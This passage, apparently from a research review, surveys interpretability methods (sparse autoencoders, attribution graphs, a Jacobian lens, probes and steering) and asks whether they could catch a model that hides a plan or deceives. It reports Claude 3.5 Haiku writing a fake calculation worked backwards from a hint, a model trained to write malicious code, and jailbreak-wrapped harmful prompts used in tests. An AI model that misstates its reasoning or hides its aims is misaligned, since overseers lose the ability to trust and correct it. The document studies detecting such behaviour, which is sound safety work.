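
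A small example has three neurons and a dictionary of four features. The directions all have length 1, the constants are zero, and the encoder weights are the same as the directions. The activations are (2, 2.25, 2).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.2 + 1.8 = 3 | 3 |
| Legal terms | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Dates | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 | 0 |
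| Computer code | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −1.8 + 1.2 = −0.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1), which is (1.8, 2.4, 2). The remaining error is (0.2, −0.15, 0). Someone reading the result sees a French legal text, and the error has no label.

This example also shows a known fault of the penalty. The squared error is 0.0625, and if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. Recording the French strength as 2.95 instead of 3 would add 0.0025 to the squared error but take 0.005 off the penalty, so training pushes the SAE to understate every feature's strength, an effect researchers call shrinkage. One remedy is the top-k rule, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the example would give the same result, with no penalty to push the 3 down.

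### Four measures of coverage

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Because this measure uses squared distances, it can make a reconstruction seem closer to the activations than it is. When an SAE explains 65 percent of the variance, the typical error is about 59 percent as long as the typical deviation from the mean, since 0.59² is about 0.35.

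The number of features active per token measures how much a person would have to read to follow the model on one word. Dead features are dictionary entries that never activate on a large sample of text. They count toward a dictionary's reported size but describe nothing.

The fourth measure is the loss in performance when researchers feed the reconstruction back into the running model in place of the original activations. They can report the result as a percentage, where 0 is the model's performance with the layer's output deleted and 100 is its normal performance. Or they can estimate how much less computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly. The second method makes the loss look worse, because the last small improvements in a large model's predictions take the most computing power.

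A dictionary can score well on all four measures even if its features make no sense to people, so researchers have to check that separately.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features.

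One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responds to a mixture of languages other than English. When the team held features like this one at a high value, the model produced matching text.

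The dictionary also contained features the team had not expected, including some for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, and the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, which the researchers called feature splitting.

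The dictionary recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's performance. Bricken and colleagues warned that this did not put them four-fifths of the way to an explanation, because they expected each further percentage point to take more features than the one before.

About eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. Many people had doubted that the method would work on a model of commercial size. The team took activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and trained three dictionaries on them.

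| Features in dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

All three dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The largest was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

Some of the features are much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and other mistakes in code. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the corrected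 code would have produced. Another feature activated on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels are right, because the team named the features by looking at text where they were active, then predicted what would happen in text where they were not. However, the team chose these features because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use each description to predict where the feature or neuron would be active. The predictions were significantly better for features on average. Most features also weren't copies of single neurons, since 82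 percent of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained with the top-k rule, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. GPT-4 was still capable, so the dictionary had captured much of the information in its activations. But it had lost roughly the improvement from the last nine-tenths of the training, which may well include the abilities that distinguish a new model from its predecessors.

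### What the dictionaries leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They then checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals, and found that whether the dictionary has a feature for a concept depends largely on how often the concept appears in text. A dictionary with N live features has roughly an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in N tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had.

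The team thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding all the model's features, though they had no estimate of the total. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. They called this untenable and asked for far more efficient algorithms.

Chris Olah took this thought further in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners, of which each neighbourhood has perhaps a hundred. Olah suggested that most of a network's features may be so rare that researchers will never resolve them without a major advance, and he called these features the "dark matter" of neural networks. Of the leading optimists, he has come closest to claiming that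 networks will stay permanently opaque, but he left open whether better methods could find the rare features, and he thought them individually less important than the common ones.

Other researchers have used the same phrase for the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the SAE's features don't add up to, rather than for missing features. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with the SAE's reconstruction does considerably more damage than a random change of the same size. Later that year Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark reported, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, and that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones. So the error contains structure that the model uses, and making the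 SAE larger doesn't reliably remove it.

A dictionary for one layer can also miss features that a model spreads over several. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it adds up the contributions of all earlier layers, but a feature that later layers help to compute would still be incomplete at the layer they studied. They considered this a fundamental problem and did not know how to solve it.

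### Whether the features belong to the model

An SAE learns from a model's activations, which depend on the text as well as the model, so some of its features could reflect patterns in the text that would show up in almost any network. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 by shuffling the entries in each of their transformer's weight matrices, which destroys what it had learned, and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features each responded to a single token, and others responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of text.

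In January 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues published a larger version of this test, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used models of several sizes and scored the features automatically by having a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where it would be active. Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Some readers took this as a sign that SAEs find nothing real.

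Critics replied that Anthropic had already run this control, and that the automatic score was at fault. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, so it scores well even though it reveals nothing about what the network has learned. The critics seem right about the features, but Heap's result still matters. Researchers can't inspect millions of features by hand, so they rely on automatic scores, and this one can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. The effects of features on the model's output are better evidence. SAEs aren't trained on these effects, so when a feature for Arabic makes Arabic more likely, that is a fact about the trained model.

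In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether SAEs trained on the same model and data would find the same features if only the random numbers from which training started were different. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of them. Bricken and colleagues had found much more agreement in the features they examined closely. For example, their Arabic feature closely matched one from a separately trained transformer, with a correlation of 0.91. But those were common features with sharp boundaries, which any dictionary would be likely to contain.

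Two dictionaries can overlap little and both be accurate, because feature splitting lets SAEs divide the same concepts in different ways. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest. Still, the low overlap undermines the idea that a dictionary is the one correct list of a model's concepts, and it means that an investigator who fails to find a feature in one dictionary might have found it in another.

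### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, MIT researcher Stephen Casper posted ten predictions about what the company's next SAE paper would contain. They are listed here in order of probability.

| Prediction | Probability | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it is coherent | 99% | Yes |
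| Steering with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE, with better results than standard methods | 20% | No |
| Using the SAE to suppress abilities that its training data did not exercise | 20% | No |
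| Detecting abnormal inputs by their large reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to a model, chosen without reference to the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper had thought three of the ten outcomes more likely than not, and only those three happened. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he had expected between three and four successes, but he still counted the paper as a disappointment. Earlier interpretability papers had already achieved the same kinds of results as the three successes. The other seven outcomes were mostly practical uses, which he thought would matter little unless they beat simpler techniques. He praised the experiments but began to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability work served its public image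 more than safety. Some readers objected that outsiders could try practical uses on smaller models, whereas only a company with a large model could find out whether the method worked on one.

The Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* let people bet play money on the list. It would resolve as yes if researchers had publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved as no on 2 June, but this is weak evidence about SAEs. Only 18 people traded, and the person who ran the market presumed that the answer was no and waited briefly for anyone to object. Reaching eight also required at least five of the seven accomplishments that Casper had called unlikely. Achieving four of those would have made it a remarkable year for the method, but the market would still have resolved as no.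 Direct comparisons with probes and prompting are a better test of usefulness.

Since then, some researchers have replaced the sparsity penalty to reduce shrinkage. Others train transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate how a layer turns its input into its output. This makes it easier to follow a computation from one feature to the next. The main gaps remain. Templeton and colleagues reissued their paper in May 2026, when the model they had described was more than two years old. In the new abstract, they still called the set of features incomplete and said that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

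### When the missing part is not a random sample

Suppose a dictionary lacked a third of a model's features, chosen at random, and ten different features were active whenever the model deceived someone. The chance that all ten were missing from the dictionary would be 1 in 59,049. An investigator who searched the dictionary and found no such features could be fairly confident that the model had none.

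Real dictionaries systematically miss concepts that are rare in the text used to train them, and a scheme that a model pursues only in unusual circumstances could be very rare. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on general text that included no conversations between users and an assistant, although the model was built to have them. The training objective adds another bias because it rewards an SAE for capturing whatever makes the activations vary most, whether or not that affects what the model does.

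The usual measures would not reveal such a gap either. If a feature were active on one token in 100 million and accounted for 5 percent of the variance on those tokens, leaving it out would lower the total variance explained by 0.00000005 percentage points. A dictionary could therefore explain 99 percent of the variance and still have no feature for the behaviour an investigator cared about.

The position may be less bad than this, partly because a model can represent something specific by combining general features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A rare plan might likewise show up as an unusual combination of common features, such as secrecy and harm. Templeton and colleagues also found that features often respond both to discussion of an idea and to instances of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities was active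 on text about vulnerabilities and on code that contained one. Ordinary text says a lot about lying, so a dictionary that learned from it will probably have features for lying, and the team found several. They hoped that such features would also respond when a model itself was lying.

But features that respond to both are harder to interpret when they activate. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet simple questions about itself, such as how it was doing, and looked for features that a question about the weather did not activate. The strongest included one for artificial intelligence escaping human control and threatening humanity, and one for people who insincerely answer that they are fine. The researchers warned against drawing conclusions about the model's motives, since it might use the first feature when explaining that it had been trained to be harmless. The dictionary alone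 doesn't show what the model is using a feature for, so an investigator who finds an alarming one must work that out by other means.

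## Attribution graphs and the tracing of single answers

A feature dictionary lists some of what a model represents, but it doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing that path, one output token at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

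### How researchers build a graph

The researchers trace a stand-in for the model, built from parts that are easier to interpret, and then return to the real model to check what they found. There are six steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's neuron layers. Like other transcoders, it predicts a layer's output from its input, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.
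2. They run the real model on one prompt, record how strongly each attention head attends to each token, and hold those values fixed.
3. At every layer and token they add an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong. The stand-in's output on this prompt then matches the model's exactly.
4. They compute how much each active feature influences each later one.
5. A pruning program keeps the features and influences that matter most to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of influences. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and lose about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
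6. They change the grouped features in the real model and see whether the effects match the graph.

Step 4 is simple because of step 2. Once attention is fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times a weight, and a feature's incoming influences add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from a Dallas feature and −0.1 from an error term. The total is 3.5. If the feature's threshold is 1, it is active at that strength. If the graph is right, reversing the sign of the Texas feature would lower the total to −0.5 and switch the "Austin" feature off.

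The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The stand-in might reach the same numbers as the real model through a different computation, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the real model until someone tests it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have seen a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending.

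In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model say the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The team tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

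For the best test, the researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found its California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed its answer in this way, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swaps in which the substitute for Texas was not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

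Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. During an intervention, the researchers hold the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. The method does not guarantee that the effect on the model's answer will match the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues regard that effect as the most important validation.

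### A planned rhyme and a sum

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the second was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in that line, by promoting a comparison. The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, and had expected it to write the second line word by word and find a rhyme at the end.

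When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70 percent of the resulting lines ended with the inserted word. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

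Haiku also added 36 and 59 in an unexpected way. One set of features estimates the answer at about 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so this explanation is not exact.

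When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which people learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do addition through a separate process. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be false without the model lying, so asking for one is a poor substitute for examining the computation itself.

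The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a list of academic citations, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Predicting the correct year, 1995, required adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the team replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Where the tracing fails

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure is their own rough judgement, and "satisfying" is open to interpretation.

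The transcoder is one source of failure. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it without the error terms in a small 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. They don't give an equivalent figure for Haiku, but the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent in Haiku, compared with 11.5 percent in the small model.

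An error term influences later features but has no explanation of its own. In one test, the team sent Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. The transcoder had been trained on more typical text, and almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention also prevents an attribution graph from showing why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, a language model will predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not how the model found it. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much simpler models with older methods. The graph for a multiple-choice question about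 the year the Second World War ended had the same gap. It traced the model's answer, B, to the letter B but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

Ameisen and colleagues propose explaining attention through pairs of features, one on the attending token and one on the token it attends to. Each pair would have a weight showing whether it raises or lowers attention. This quickly becomes unwieldy, because two tokens with a hundred active features apiece produce 10,000 pairs, and a model may spread one attention pattern over several heads.

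The graphs also omit inactive features, some of which matter because other features have suppressed them. By default, Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku will therefore name the sport Michael Jordan plays, but won't name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the team activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. The team had to compare prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names to find this mechanism.

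Tracing a circuit also takes a few hours of work, by Anthropic's estimate, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues, who have had the most practice, usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting validation. Each graph explains only one token, so tracing every token of a 300-token answer separately would take 300 to 600 hours at that rate, although neighbouring graphs would overlap a good deal.

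### One answer and all the others

An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt helps explain why the model answered "Austin". Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do on prompts that nobody has traced. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to predicting this because each graph takes its attention values and error terms from a single prompt.

The transcoder does contain weights that stay the same on every prompt, and in principle these could describe the model's general methods. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with addition, where they could check features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections made sense. Outside addition, the connections often made no sense, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them that don't affect what the model does. Even simple mechanisms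 were hard to follow from one prompt to another. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

This evidence supports the default claim that inspecting the weights doesn't explain a network's behaviour. Finding the step through Texas took a second network with 30 million features, purpose-built software and trained people, rather than a reading of Haiku's weights. Lindsey and colleagues describe "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding.

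The warning that studying a network's internals would not be useful holds up less well, at least for single answers. Researchers asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily compute, and gave it a wrong hint about the final answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the attribution graph showed it working backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value that would lead there. This is a small example of what a safety investigator would want to find out, because the graph showed how the model's stated reasoning was false.

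Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous plan, and that tracing would expose such a plan a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If investigators find nothing, the probability falls only to 7.7 percent. The detection rate here is borrowed from the success rate above for illustration, because nobody has measured how often the method detects plans. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn of "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

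### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that lets outsiders make their own graphs and change features to test them. It works on models whose weights anyone can download, and the website Neuronpedia has an interface for it (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library needs a model that already has transcoders, which can be expensive to train.

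A year later, the company's researchers described a method that requires no dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations changes the activations at the model's final layer, there and at later tokens. They average this over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. For a set of activations h, the reading is

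softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the activations generally make the model likely to say, rather than their effect in one context. Once the researchers have J, they can apply it to any prompt without building a graph.

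On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing substitutes at random from the same category. The expected new answer ranked first in 54 percent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the spider direction did not simply encode the answer 8.

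The researchers also checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activations. They used a separate method to find the model's representation of an intermediate step, then split it into two parts, one built from up to 25 word directions and the other containing the remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the word directions downstream.

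Some of the model's behavior does not depend on these directions. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named the language correctly, but it answered "French" after the team replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The same swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

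Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for speech and deliberate thought while most processing goes on unnoticed. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside responses, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, found many parallels but noted that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace. In another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. The success rates above still come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

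The lens misses a lot. It mostly produces noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit into a single token. The word directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, and routine processing can bypass them. For example, a model tracks the length of a line of text to break it in the right place, but no number appeared in the readings until someone asked the model for the count. The lens might also miss a deceptive habit if training had made it equally routine.

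The readings can also include words that the model isn't using. "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model was continuing the passage, where swapping the word made no difference, as when it was naming the language. The team found "secretly" and "trick" in the readings of a model trained to write malicious code, which is the kind of sign an investigator would hope for. But as with an alarming SAE feature, only further tests would show what the model was using them for.

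## Interpretability methods compared with simpler ones

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a lot of computing power to train, and people then have to work out what their features mean. In early 2025, three teams compared them with simpler techniques, as Stephen Casper had wanted, on two tasks: detecting a chosen property from a model's activations, and steering, which means altering the activations as the model runs to change its behaviour. The SAEs usually did worse. Researchers disagree about what these results imply, because how well a method detects a property may not reflect how much it explains.

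### Detecting harmful requests

The main alternative to SAEs for detection is the linear probe. It learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples, then compares the weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few SAE features instead of the raw activations.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing both kinds of probe on a safety task, detecting user prompts that ask for something harmful. They cared most about prompts unlike those in the training data, where they expected the SAE probe to do better. A probe that can use thousands of activations may learn accidental patterns in its examples, and one restricted to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to.

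The team made the prompts hard to classify. They hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and they put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

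The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features separated them and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. They suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, but training them further on chats closed only about half the gap.

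Part of the problem is that the SAE discards useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The discarded information was therefore useful mainly for unfamiliar prompts. The team could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept of it.

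The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the test data. In an early version of the test, one SAE feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but it turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways before the final comparison. The linear probe would otherwise have learned them too, so some of its score is due to the SAEs.

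### A wider set of detection tasks

A single task could suit SAEs poorly by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 tasks, such as detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. The study used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

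The team imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then measures it on fresh data. They tested whether the researcher would do better by adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods, which were logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe) and four other kinds of classifier. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method sometimes wins on the validation set by luck.

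Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average under any of these conditions. The researchers also changed the test examples in eight datasets, for instance by altering the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and plain logistic regression often generalised better than the SAE probes.

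Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when the probe could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team found that a probe that learns which tokens to attend to could do about as well. They also matched the SAEs' success at exposing faults in datasets by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they left open the possibility that some future form of SAE might be more useful than current ones.

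### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection, on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept they had a language model write texts that did or did not contain it, 144 for training and about 72 for testing detection. To test steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction, pushed it towards the concept, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

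3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as when a model writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
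| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is one of the simplest methods that use activations. It averages the activations on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept.

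Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a published list of labels for SAE features, which should have given the SAEs an advantage. But an automatic process had written those labels, and the team blames them for some of the poor result. When the team used the training texts instead of the label to choose each feature, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The higher detection score only matches that of counting words, though word counts may do unusually well on texts that a language model wrote on request.

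The linear probe ranks near the top at detecting concepts but at the bottom at steering, so the direction that best reveals a concept evidently doesn't always make the model express it. Nearly every method that edits activations steered far worse than prompting did, so SAEs were not especially bad at it.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen partly defended the SAEs. They suspected that the labels were the main problem, so they replaced them with the tags that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the SAE features then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

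That is a large improvement, but the comparison favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that matched common topics well, and they took the LoRA score from Wu's results on a different list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so some of the gain comes from easier concepts. But the features now scored nearly as high as prompting on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that the new labels describe what the features cause. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and recommend it more for checking explanations than for use in products.

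### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All these tests begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are the wrong tool for this. Researchers who know what they want to detect can label examples and train a probe, while those who don't have nothing to label and can use an SAE to get a list of candidates. In the paper, an "unknown" concept is one that the researcher could not have named as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, someone may know what surprise is but not that it predicts which headlines people click on.

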